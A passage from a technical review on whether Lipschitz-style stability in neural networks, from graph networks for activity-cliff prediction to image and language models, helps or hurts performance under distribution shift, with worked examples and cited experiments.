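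Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026), in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, trained graph networks with extra loss terms that push apart molecules with different activities. This separated the representations much more clearly by activity. Some of the losses slightly reduced errors on cliff compounds, but the effect varied between datasets. The researchers see no clear gain in predicting activity.

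### Lower stability

Stability keeps similar inputs close together in the representation. Lower stability keeps different inputs apart. A representation R is lower-Lipschitz if, for some c above 0 and every pair of inputs,

‖R(x) − R(y)‖ ≥ c · d(x, y),

where d is the distance between inputs. If R places a cliff pair a distance s apart, the layers that read R need a Lipschitz constant of at least D/s. For the example pair, that is 29.8 if s is 0.05 and 14,900 if s is 0.0001. If s is 0, no later layer can tell the molecules apart.

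The lower-Hölder condition is weaker because it replaces d with d^α, where α is at least 1. A larger α allows nearby inputs to have closer representations. For inputs 0.01 apart, the guaranteed separation is 0.01c when α = 1, 0.001c when α = 1.5 and 0.000001c when α = 3.

Davidson and Dym calculate α for networks that apply a function to each element of a collection and add up the results (*On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, 2024). Most message-passing networks treat an atom's neighbours this way. Davidson and Dym average the separation over random weights, so two inputs can count as separated even if some weights fail to separate them.

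Pairs of collections like {−0.1, 0.1} and {−0.2, 0.2} illustrate the problem. Suppose the network subtracts a number b from each element, applies ReLU and adds up the results. With b = −0.5, the first collection gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and the second gives 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. With b = 0.5, both give 0. The outputs differ only when b is between −0.2 and 0.2, where the second collection's elements fall on opposite sides of the bend in the ReLU function.

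The same problem affects every ReLU-sum network, however wide. Such a network has finitely many bends, so it has a straight stretch somewhere. Two different collections within that stretch produce the same output if they have the same number of elements and the same total, so the network is never injective.

When the example shrinks to {−ε, ε} and {−2ε, 2ε}, the chance that a random b falls in the useful range is proportional to ε, and so is the difference in output when it does. The average squared difference is then proportional to ε³, and its square root to ε^1.5. Davidson and Dym prove that α = 3/2 is the right exponent for ReLU sums, provided the range of b covers all the elements.

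Smooth activations such as the sigmoid can make the sum injective, but they separate some collections even more weakly. For collections of up to n elements, α is at least n. With n = 4, shrinking the elements in the worst pairs of collections tenfold shrinks the difference in output about 10,000-fold. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023) proves that no activation function makes a sum stable in both directions.

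This problem gets worse with depth. Davidson and Dym measure the distance between graphs with Tree Mover's Distance and prove that, for a graph network with K layers, α is at least 1 + (K + 1)/2 with ReLU and at least 2^(K+1) with smooth activations. With three layers, these lower bounds are 3 and 16. They also introduce SortMPNN, which sorts the neighbours' values before combining them and achieves α = 1 at any depth.

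To test the theory, they built pairs of trees from collections like the ones above and trained networks to tell the trees in each pair apart. SortMPNN and a network that adapts b to its inputs scored 100%. GIN, GCN and three other sum- or attention-based networks scored 50%, the same as guessing.

The benefit was small on real molecules. SortMPNN scored 83.55% on the NCI1 compounds, against 82.7% for GIN. On ZINC, SortMPNN beat GIN in five of eight comparisons where each was used as a component of a larger model. Real molecules may contain few of the worst cases, because atoms have discrete labels and only a few neighbours each. These experiments don't test distribution shift.

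### Networks with both properties

A bi-Lipschitz network satisfies both conditions, so the distance between two representations is between c and C times the distance between the inputs. *FSW-GNN* achieves this by replacing the sum over neighbours with a different way of combining their features. It projects the features onto a direction, sorts the resulting numbers, treats the sorted list as a step function and records how strongly that function varies at a chosen frequency. It repeats this for many directions and frequencies, and also records the number of neighbours.

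Sorting removes the cancellation in the earlier example, since (−0.1, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.2) are different lists. The proof assumes bounded features and a maximum graph size. It compares two piecewise-linear functions, the distance between graphs and the distance between their representations. Both are zero for exactly the same pairs of graphs, so on a bounded domain each is at most a constant multiple of the other. But the proof gives no values for c and C, and their ratio may grow with depth.

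In synthetic tasks where a signal had to travel up to 15 steps across a graph, *FSW-GNN* was the only network tested that scored 100% on all three graph shapes. This is evidence that it preserves information well, but not that it predicts well under distribution shift.

A bi-Lipschitz representation also can't remove the conflict between stability and cliffs. It keeps the two inputs in a cliff pair distinct, but if they are a distance r apart and their correct answers differ by D, the whole model still needs a Lipschitz constant of at least D/r to predict both correctly.

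### Image classifiers that ignore too much

Research on image classifiers has found the same conflict. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) argues that a classifier can be too sensitive to changes that don't matter or too invariant to changes that do. On the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of ImageNet, the researchers could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. They attribute this invariance partly to the standard training loss.

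Training for stability can make the second kind of error more common. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to keep their predictions constant under any pixel change up to a given size were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that altered the correct label but not the prediction. This can happen for the reason given in the D/r argument. If some change within the permitted size turns one digit into another, a classifier that keeps its prediction constant under all such changes must get one of the two images wrong.

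### Could a better distance resolve the conflict?

An advocate of stability can reply that the problem is the choice of distance. If the distance counts edits that change the correct answer as large and other edits as small, D/r is moderate everywhere. A stable model can then still give very different outputs for two inputs that the original distance counted as close.

A distance that gives more weight to the features that matter more tightens the bound when the shift is mainly in features that matter little. Suppose two features, u and v, describe each molecule and the correct answer is u + 15v. If the distance is the change in u plus the change in v, the true function and a perfect model each have Lipschitz constant 15. For a shift that moves every molecule by 1 in u, the bound on the gap is (15 + 15) × 1 = 30. If the distance counts changes in v fifteen times, both constants fall to 1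 and the bound falls to (1 + 1) × 1 = 2. But for a shift of 1 in v, the new distance makes W equal to 15, so the bound is 30 with either distance.

Such a distance is hard to find. An edit that ruins a molecule's binding to one protein may be harmless to its binding with another, so the distance has to depend on the task.

Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues compared fifteen fixed distances on three proteins. On a coronavirus protein, one common fingerprint distance gave 142 cliffs at 90% similarity and another gave 7,903. Part of this difference arises because 90% is a stricter standard in some measures than in others. But none of the fifteen did well on every test. For example, all six fingerprint distances treat mirror-image molecules as identical, although such molecules can have very different potencies.

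They also examined how often D/r takes extreme values. On the coronavirus protein, eleven of the fifteen distances produced no more extreme values than expected from a smooth random landscape. On the dopamine D2 receptor, all fifteen produced more. So the choice of distance accounts for some cliffs, but none of these standard distances made activity on the D2 receptor smooth.

Training can also teach a model where its output should change sharply. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, gave extra weight to training molecules whose similar neighbours have very different property values. On a dataset of lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a compound dissolves in fat, this narrowed the error gap between regions with many such sharp differences, or cliffs, and smooth regions by up to 30%. It also reduced overall error by 9.7%. Improving accuracy on cliffs therefore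 needn't reduce it elsewhere.

They also found that errors are at least 15% higher in cliff-heavy regions of QM9, a dataset of small molecules, but this result is harder to interpret. Even in the group with the most severe cliffs, the paired molecules had an average similarity of only about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the pairs were probably not cliffs in the usual sense.

PrismNet, introduced in *Spectral Decomposition of Chemical Semantics for Activity Cliffs-Aware Molecular Property Prediction* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), instead processes the smooth and rough parts of a molecule's features separately. Its designers expect cliffs to show up in the rough part, which a model must suppress to withstand noise, according to the theorem by Guo and colleagues. PrismNet achieved state-of-the-art results across 64 benchmarks, 30 of them for activity cliffs, but it also uses pretraining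 and several other additions, so the separation may not be the reason.

The best evidence for the reply under an actual shift is still the experiment with simulated robots. The encoder trained to tell different physics apart beat the merely smooth one on all eight unfamiliar tests with Walker2d and Ant. For molecules, a direct test would measure how much one model's predictions change under edits known to be harmless and under edits known to create cliffs, then check that model's error on new scaffolds.

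## What if the shift is large or changes what the features mean?

The argument for stability fails when the target data is far from the training data, or when a feature that predicted the label in training stops doing so. It also fails at activity cliffs, where similar molecules have very different activity, even when the test molecules are close to the training data.

### When the bound exceeds any possible error

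When the model predicts a probability, the bound is useless once it reaches 1, because the error can never be larger than 1. If the ID error is 0.1 and the model and the true function each have a Lipschitz constant of only 0.05, the bound reaches 1 when the Wasserstein distance W is 9. A difference of ten atoms per molecule makes W at least 20 in Tree Mover's Distance, which puts the bound at 2.1 or more.

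When the shift is large, the error depends on how the model extrapolates beyond its training data. Suppose the source inputs x are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the target is the source shifted right by 1 or 2, and the correct answer is x². Three models fit the source perfectly but differ above x = 1.

| Prediction above x = 1 | Lipschitz constant up to x = 3 | OOD error, shift of 1 | OOD error, shift of 2 | Bound, shift of 2 |
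|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 16 |
| Straight line 2x − 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 16 |
| x² | 6 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The only correct model is also the least stable. The constant model and the straight line have the same Lipschitz constant and the same bound, but the constant model's error is more than twice as large.

### What networks do far from their data

Outside its training range, a ReLU network usually continues in a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved this for an idealised two-layer network that is infinitely wide and trained in infinitesimal steps. Along any ray from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the distance travelled. Every finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear because it has finitely many bends, but in experiments with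 ordinary networks this happened almost immediately outside the range, and linear fits explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions.

These networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but did well on linear ones. More data from the same range doesn't solve the problem. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 with small ReLU networks. Adding training points cut the error inside that range by almost a factor of ten, mostly by moving the existing bends to better places, but the outermost straight pieces still extended indefinitely.

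Even when the target function is linear, a network can extrapolate badly if its training data cover too few directions. If every training input is positive and the correct answer is x, the functions x and ReLU(x) both fit perfectly and both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. At x = −10, however, the first gives −10 and the second gives 0. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input dimension constant in the training data or restricted some dimensions to one sign, the errors outside the training data were much larger.

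*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that other networks' predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is usually close to the best single prediction for the whole training set. The two findings are compatible, since an unfamiliar image need not lie further along a ray from the origin. If 80% of a chemist's training compounds are active, such a model would give every very unfamiliar compound about an 80% probability of being active. This prediction is cautious and very stable, but the chemist can't use it to rank the compounds.

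### Fit to the task

Graph networks can extrapolate well when their architecture does the nonlinear part of the task. For example, Xu and colleagues studied the task of finding the length of the shortest path to a node. For each node, a standard algorithm repeatedly adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting edge and takes the smallest result. A graph network that also takes a minimum over neighbours only has to learn the addition, which is linear. If it sums over neighbours instead, its learned parts have to approximate the minimum, and the approximation fails outside the training range.

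The experiments supported this. Networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well on shortest paths, as did networks with a built-in maximum on finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has. Sum-based networks did not extrapolate well, although they predicted much better on graphs similar to those in training. The maximum network did worse after training on rings or ladders, where the nodes have nearly the same number of neighbours.

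These results support stability for some tasks at most. Taking a maximum is more stable than taking a sum over many nodes, but when the task is to count atoms, the sum is correct at every size, while the maximum doesn't change as identical atoms are added.

A third task separates stability from fit more clearly. The network had to predict how objects move under gravity, with masses or distances it hadn't seen in training. Xu and colleagues improved extrapolation by adding an input feature for each pair of objects: the mass of one times the displacement between them, divided by the cube of their distance. This feature adds no information, but it makes the remaining calculation linear. It is also highly unstable. Halving the distance between two objects quadruples its magnitude, and it has no finite Lipschitz constant as the distance approaches zero.

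For physical laws, *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) suggests combining neural networks with symbolic models, which can contain the right operations explicitly. This requires a known rule, and none is known for protein binding.

### A stable feature that reverses

Xu and colleagues also connect their condition on the training data to spurious correlations. If every camel in the training images stands in a desert, the data lacks the combination "camel on grass", and the network may get such images wrong.

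A spurious feature can also be the most stable one. Suppose two numbers describe each molecule. The coarse feature u is 10 or −10, depending on which of two large chemical series the molecule belongs to. The fine feature v is 1 or −1, depending on a small group of atoms that determines activity. The correct answer is v. In training, all the active molecules come from one series and all the inactive ones from the other, so (u, v) is either (10, 1) or (−10, −1), equally often. At test the pattern reverses, and the molecules are (−10, 1) and (10, −1).

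One model predicts u/10 and the other predicts v.

| Model | Lipschitz constant | Change in input that reverses the prediction | ID error | OOD error | Bound on OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u/10 | 0.1 | More than 10 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 |
| v | 1 | More than 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The model that uses u is ten times as stable and has the better guarantee, but all of its test predictions are wrong. The optimal transport plan changes only v, so W = 2, and the bound uses this value and the true function's constant of 1. Both models have perfect in-distribution scores, so a chemist who used stability to break the tie would choose the wrong one.

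Whether this is a covariate or a concept shift depends on the representation. If the representation keeps both features, the correct label for any given pair of feature values stays the same, so this is a covariate shift. If it keeps only u, the relation between u and the label reverses completely, which is a concept shift.

### Ordinary training can prefer the wrong feature

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on nearly this problem. The coarse feature had size 10 and agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The fine feature had size 1 and always agreed with the label. The other 298 features were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier got every training example right but less than 40% of the test examples, which is worse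 than the 50% expected from guessing.

This happens because, on data that a linear model can separate, standard training approaches the classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every example a margin (the score multiplied by the label) of at least 1. The norm of a linear model's weights is also its Lipschitz constant, so this is the most stable classifier that achieves these margins. Using u requires a weight of only 0.1, whereas using v requires a weight of 1.

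The coarse feature misclassifies the remaining 10% of training examples, and the classifier uses the noise features to fit them. In 298 dimensions, a small weight on each noise feature can correct these examples while barely affecting the others. The correction doesn't carry over to new data.

Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that favour equal margins on all examples. They prove that when there are more training examples than features, any linear classifier with equal margins uses v alone. At a margin of 1, this classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1, higher than that of the classifier that fails. Their losses also reduced reliance on spurious features in several image and text tasks.

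### Matching representations can't repair a changed rule

Shen and colleagues trained a representation to have the same distribution in source and target. In the two-feature example, a representation containing only u already meets this condition, because u is 10 for half the molecules and −10 for the other half in both. The Wasserstein distance between the source and target distributions of u is therefore zero, even though the labels are reversed.

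Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which the source is uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 otherwise. The target is uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 otherwise. On the original inputs, a classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both. A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1, but their labels are then opposite at every point. Any classifier that uses this representation is wrong on exactly one of the two distributions at each point, so its ID and OOD errors add up to 1.

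The representation in this example is also stable, because it never increases the distance between two data points. It maps the inputs −0.3 and 1.7 to the same value, 0.7, although their correct labels are 1 and 0.

Zhao and colleagues account for this with a bound that includes the average difference between the two labelling rules, as the first bound by Ben-David and colleagues does. Matching the distributions removes the distance between them but can increase the difference between the rules, and in the example it makes that difference as large as possible.

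They also prove that matching representations must cause errors when label proportions differ. Suppose 90% of source molecules and 70% of target molecules are active. If the representations match perfectly, their theorem implies that the ID and OOD errors add up to at least 2.3%. A simpler argument raises this minimum to 20%, because the classifier must label the same share of molecules active in both distributions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore calls methods that match representations while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ.

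Zhao and colleagues transferred digit classifiers between three datasets. Accuracy on the target data rose quickly and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept increasing. This fits the theorem, because the datasets had different label proportions. But the decline may have another cause, because the matching method trains two networks against each other, which may create other problems over long runs.

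Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the difference between two labelling rules is hard to define when the distributions don't overlap. In a scaffold split, for example, the training data don't determine which labels the source rule would give the test scaffolds. They pair source and target inputs with a transport plan and compare the labels within each pair. For absolute error, this bounds the shift gap by the model's Lipschitz constant times the distance between inputs, plus the average difference between paired labels.

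This lets one estimate the label term from samples, but the term no longer isolates concept shift. In the two-feature example, the optimal plan pairs (10, 1) with (10, −1), whose labels differ by 2, so the label term is 2 even though every molecule's correct answer stays the same.

### Adversarial training and image backgrounds

Adversarial training is meant to make a model stable by training it on each input after the most damaging small change. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that this training can increase reliance on spurious features. In the paper's linear model, an attacker who can change the input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε can increase each absolute error by up to ε times the norm of the weights.

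Suppose a genuine feature and a spurious one are equally informative in training. Putting a weight of 1 on the genuine feature gives a Euclidean norm of 1. Putting 0.5 on each gives about 0.71, so using the spurious feature makes the model more stable. If the attacker may instead change every feature by up to ε, the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases. Spreading the weights helps against this attack only if the spurious feature has a larger scale and so needs a smaller weight, as u does in the two-feature example.

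Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained image networks, ten for each kind of attack, with ordinarily trained ones. On ImageNet-9, which places objects on new backgrounds, they measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained against Euclidean attacks and five of the ten trained against the other kind. For one network trained against Euclidean attacks, the relative fall was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. On Waterbirds, where land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, the corresponding counts were ten and six.

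The harm from adversarial training depended on the type of shift. When blur and other corruptions degraded whole images, adversarially trained networks kept about the same fraction of their ordinary accuracy as other networks. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings, they kept a smaller fraction than the others. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations that no longer hold in ObjectNet. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so the background experiments are better evidence for their explanation.

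They also tested the effect in the other direction by giving each training image a slight colour tint that correlated with its class. Networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate under attack when the test images had the same tints. A spurious feature can therefore make a model more stable, at least while the correlation holds.

Later work found exceptions. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied linear classifiers on synthetic data with one genuine and one spurious feature. Training against small changes to every feature reduced reliance on the spurious feature when its correlation with the label was moderate. It also helped when the correlation was strong, if the genuine feature separated the classes more clearly. Training against Euclidean perturbations did not reliably help. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites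 an ImageNet study that found that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on how the model is trained.

### Two meanings of "stable"

Puli and colleagues call v the stable feature and u the unstable one. The labels would be swapped if "stable" meant insensitive to small input changes. In research on invariant learning, a feature is stable if its relation to the label stays the same across environments, which are groups of data collected under different conditions. Such a feature may still be very sensitive to small edits to the input. For example, an activity cliff can be stable in this sense if the same one-atom change always ruins binding.

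A Lipschitz constant depends only on a network's inputs and outputs, so it can't be used to tell whether a feature's relation to the label will last. Invariant learning compares environments to find features whose relation to the label stays the same. Suppose feature u agrees with the label in 90% of molecules from one laboratory and 70% from another, while feature v always agrees in both. We can then tell from the difference that u is unreliable. If u also agreed perfectly in both laboratories, the data would give no reason to prefer v.

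### Does the type of shift predict where stability helps?

The *GOOD* benchmark could help answer this because it builds both covariate and concept splits from the same data. In the covariate splits, whole groups, such as certain scaffolds or sizes, appear only in the test data. In the concept splits, the training and test data contain the same groups, but the correlation between group and label changes.

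On real molecules, Gui and colleagues create this correlation by choosing which molecules go into each part, without changing any labels. They also assume that some features of the graph fully determine the label. The true function is therefore the same on both sides of a concept split, as in the two-feature example, and the Lipschitz bound still applies. A model fails because it learned to use the group to predict the label.

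The table shows the shift gaps of an ordinarily trained network. None of the ten training methods in the benchmark directly controls stability. Mixup comes closest, because its blended examples encourage predictions to change gradually. The last two columns show how much Mixup changed the OOD score.

| Data and grouping | Covariate gap | Concept gap | Mixup, covariate | Mixup, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
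| HIV inhibition, scaffold | 13.21 | 11.89 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| HIV inhibition, size | 23.78 | 24.79 | −0.91 | +1.61 |
| 128 bioassays, scaffold | 16.56 | 4.32 | −0.30 | −1.85 |
| 128 bioassays, size | 16.45 | 17.18 | −0.80 | −2.00 |
| Coloured digits, colour | 49.36 | 47.13 | −2.13 | −1.91 |
| Synthetic shapes, base graph | 23.94 | 10.58 | +1.42 | −3.81 |
| Synthetic shapes, size | 40.54 | 20.98 | −0.26 | −2.94 |
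| Sentences, length | 8.52 | 22.00 | −0.42 | +0.91 |

Covariate shift produces the larger gap in five of the eight rows, and also in both splits of ZINC, which the table omits because its metric is an error instead of a score. One reason is that the test graphs can fall far outside the training range. According to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), the synthetic training graphs in the covariate size split have 6 to 45 nodes and the test graphs have 68 to 155. The covariate splits therefore test extrapolation as well, and the benchmark doesn't separate the type of shift from its size.

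Mixup lowered the OOD score by an average of 0.5 points under covariate shift and 1.3 under concept shift. An advocate of stability would predict the larger drop under concept shift, but the order reverses without the two rows for synthetic shapes. Mixup is also a crude substitute for a stability constraint, and Gui and colleagues blame its poor results on the simple way it blends graphs.

The distinction between concept shift and covariate shift was more informative for DIR, a method that tries to find the part of each graph that causes the label. On HIV inhibition split by size, DIR raised the OOD score from 63.26 to 72.61 under concept shift but lowered it from 59.94 to 57.11 under covariate shift. It did much worse than ordinary training on several other datasets. IRM, the best-known method of invariant learning, performed about as well as ordinary training overall. The benchmark may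 partly explain these results, because it deliberately gives its training environments similar correlations between group and label, which leaves such methods little to learn from.

A direct test would train the same network once with SPE and once with SignNet on both kinds of split, using test graphs at similar distances from the training data. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) came fairly close by testing graph transformers with random-walk encodings on *GOOD*, but it used only the covariate splits.

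## Does stability predict performance under shift in image and text models?

Researchers have trained far more models on images and text than on molecules, so they can test two claims that the *DrugOOD* scores don't settle. The first is that training a model to be more stable lowers its OOD error. The second is that ranking trained models by measured stability also ranks them by OOD error.

### Adversarial training and corrupted images

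Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) make the most direct argument for the causal claim in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*. They define stability by changes in the loss rather than the output. For each training example, they take the largest change in loss that any perturbation up to a given size can cause, then average these changes over the examples to get ε.

The simpler of their two main theorems covers shifts that move every bit of probability by at most r. Suppose ε is the average for perturbations of size 2r. Then, with probability at least 1 − θ, the worst OOD error under any such shift differs from the training error by at most

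ε + M · √( ((2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/θ)) / n ),

where M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of input values, D is the diameter of the region containing the data, and n is the number of training examples. The ε is the familiar stability argument, since every target input lies near some source input. The square root covers the uncertainty from having only a sample of the source. It doesn't grow with the size of the network, which Yi and colleagues count as an advantage over other bounds.

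It is still far too large to use. An image in CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. If these are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and r is 8/255, a common size in adversarial training, the power of 2d would be about 10^7,700 even if D were only 1. Dividing by 50,000 makes little difference.

They also prove that adversarial training finds a robust model, assuming the loss bends downwards as the perturbation grows. Networks of the kind they tested don't satisfy this assumption, because the usual cross-entropy loss of a ReLU classifier is straight or bends upwards within each linear piece of the network.

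The evidence therefore has to come from experiments. Yi and colleagues trained a 34-layer image network in three ways: normally, against attacks of limited Euclidean size, and against attacks that may change every pixel by a limited amount. They tested the networks on images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The table shows accuracy in per cent, for the most severe corruptions on CIFAR-10 and averaged over five levels of severity on ImageNet.

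| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.82 | 57.75 | 74.01 | 14.97 |
| Euclidean attacks | 94.93 | 71.00 | 73.66 | 36.26 |
| Per-pixel attacks | 93.48 | 73.78 | 68.36 | 33.38 |

These large gains came from changing the training while keeping the architecture, so this is a better test of the causal claim than any comparison on *DrugOOD*. On CIFAR-10, the gains were largest for the corruptions that most resemble the attacks. Training against per-pixel attacks raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 34.75% to 80.18%, but lowered it in fog from 67.03% to 41.00% and at reduced contrast from 36.83% to 16.10%.

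Yi and colleagues suspect that fog and low contrast rescale the perturbations. This seems plausible because reducing the contrast of two photographs also shrinks the difference between them. A network that has learned to ignore small pixel changes may then ignore the remaining difference between a cat and a dog.

The size of the benefit on CIFAR-10 also depends on image resolution. In a later experiment, Yi and colleagues enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels before training. This change alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images from 57.75% to 68.59%, and the advantage of per-pixel adversarial training shrank from 16.0 points to 4.0. Attacks of the same strength may not be comparable across resolutions, but the results suggest that much of the original gain came from a weak baseline.

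On ImageNet, the ordinary network kept 20% of its clean accuracy, while the network trained against Euclidean attacks kept 49%. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Moayeri and colleagues, who saw almost no such benefit under corruption. The two teams used different networks and attack sizes, which may explain some of the difference.

When Yi and colleagues increased the attack size on CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to lost clean accuracy, which eventually outweighs the benefit of extra robustness. The family of straight lines with different slopes followed the same pattern.

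### Adversarial pretraining

A network can also learn stable features on one task and use them on another. Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarial pretraining can improve generalisation on later tasks. They trained the network again on labelled data from the new task, so their results show how useful its features are for learning that task, not how well a model performs under shift without further training.

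Yi and colleagues used the same set-up to study shift as well. They pretrained networks on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 68.59% without pretraining, 69.69% after ordinary pretraining and about 70.7% after either kind of adversarial pretraining, a small gain for a procedure that takes a lot of computation. Ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with per-pixel attacks gave 73.86%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

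### Photographs that nobody has altered

Corruptions are synthetic shifts, made by applying a known operation to existing images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether the same methods help when the test images are new photographs instead of altered ones. They evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including a new test set collected with ImageNet's original procedure (ImageNetV2), photographs of household objects (ObjectNet) and video frames.

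They score each method in two ways. Effective robustness is a network's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary network with the same ID accuracy. Relative robustness is the change in OOD accuracy that the method produces. Suppose ordinary networks with ID accuracies of 76% and 70% typically score 65% and 58% out of distribution. If adversarial training takes a network from 76% to 70% in distribution and from 65% to 61% out of distribution, its effective robustness is +3 points and its relative robustness is −4. The network is more accurate on the shifted data than its new ID accuracy would suggest, but less accurate there than it was before adversarial training.

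The video tests gave a very similar result. For each video, Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on a chosen frame with accuracy on the worst of the frames just before and after it, which look almost the same to a person. This is about as favourable to stability as a natural test could be. On the two video datasets, adversarially trained networks had average effective robustness of +6.7 and +4.9 points. For the networks built on ResNet50, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Stability training reduced the drop in accuracy from the shift, as the theory predicts, but OOD error still went up.

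Across the other natural shifts, most of the methods gave no effective robustness. Networks trained on larger and more varied datasets were the main exceptions, but their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 image classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. Another, trained on 300 million other images, lost 0.2.

The two sets of results are consistent because they involve different types of shift. Noise changes each pixel a little, which is the kind of change adversarial training prepares a network for. A new photograph of the same kind of object differs in nearly every pixel, so it is very distant in pixel space. Yi and colleagues say that their bounds don't apply to such distant data, and give cartoons of familiar objects as an example. Where the added stability helps little, the loss of accuracy on clean images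 carries over to the new data. Adversarial training can also increase reliance on backgrounds, as the previous section described.

### Smoother language models

Results for text are more encouraging, although the effects are modest. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on text from one source and tested it on text from another, which is a natural shift. For example, they trained it on short expert film reviews and tested it on long amateur ones. The attacks changed the numbers that represent each word, because a word itself can't be changed by a tiny amount.

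Training against Euclidean attacks beat ordinary training in six of eight transfers, and training against the other kind of attack did so in seven. The average gains were 1.1 and 1.5 points, respectively. The largest single gain was 5.6 points, for judging how similar two news sentences are, and the largest loss was 1.0 point. On reviews and on textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), ID accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the main drawback of adversarial training on images didn't appear. Yi and colleagues don't report the variation between training runs, and differences of a point can easily come from the random seed.

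Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, intervened on stability more directly by penalising the first and second derivatives of the network's layers with respect to their inputs. This penalty acts on the quantity that the Lipschitz constant limits. On GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, it made models more robust to noise in the word representations and to masked words. It also improved performance on both familiar data and unseen domains. Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unseen domains too, so effective robustness would be the right measure of whether the gain on unseen domains is larger than the gain on familiar data would predict. It may not be.

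Yi and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps language models under shift because it makes them stable. When they perturbed inputs slightly, BERT's internal representations moved less than those of an untrained copy, and those of RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, moved less still. However, RoBERTa was also trained on much more text. In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, only more varied data helped reliably, so such data may improve both stability and OOD accuracy without either causing the other.

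### Measuring stability by counting changed predictions

A stability score could still be useful for choosing among trained models, even if raising it does little good. Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022) ran the largest favourable study, *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*. They made ten altered copies of each test input and ran the model on all eleven versions. The input's score is the share of versions that receive the most common prediction. If the model labels eight of the eleven versions of a photograph "cat", the score is 8/11, or 0.73, whether or not the photograph shows a cat. The model's neighbourhood invariance is the average score over the test set.

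The calculation needs unlabelled target data but no access to the weights. It also avoids the rescaling problem of the product bound, because it depends only on what the model predicts. But it isn't a Lipschitz constant, because multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by ten raises the Lipschitz constant tenfold and leaves every prediction, and therefore the invariance, unchanged. A network whose outputs change steeply can also have perfect invariance if its inputs are far from the boundary between classes.

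Ng and colleagues applied the score to 4,644 models across more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. About 80% of the models classify text, by predicting the star rating of an Amazon review or judging textual entailment. The rest classify images. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A τ of 0.72 means 86% of pairs are in the right order.

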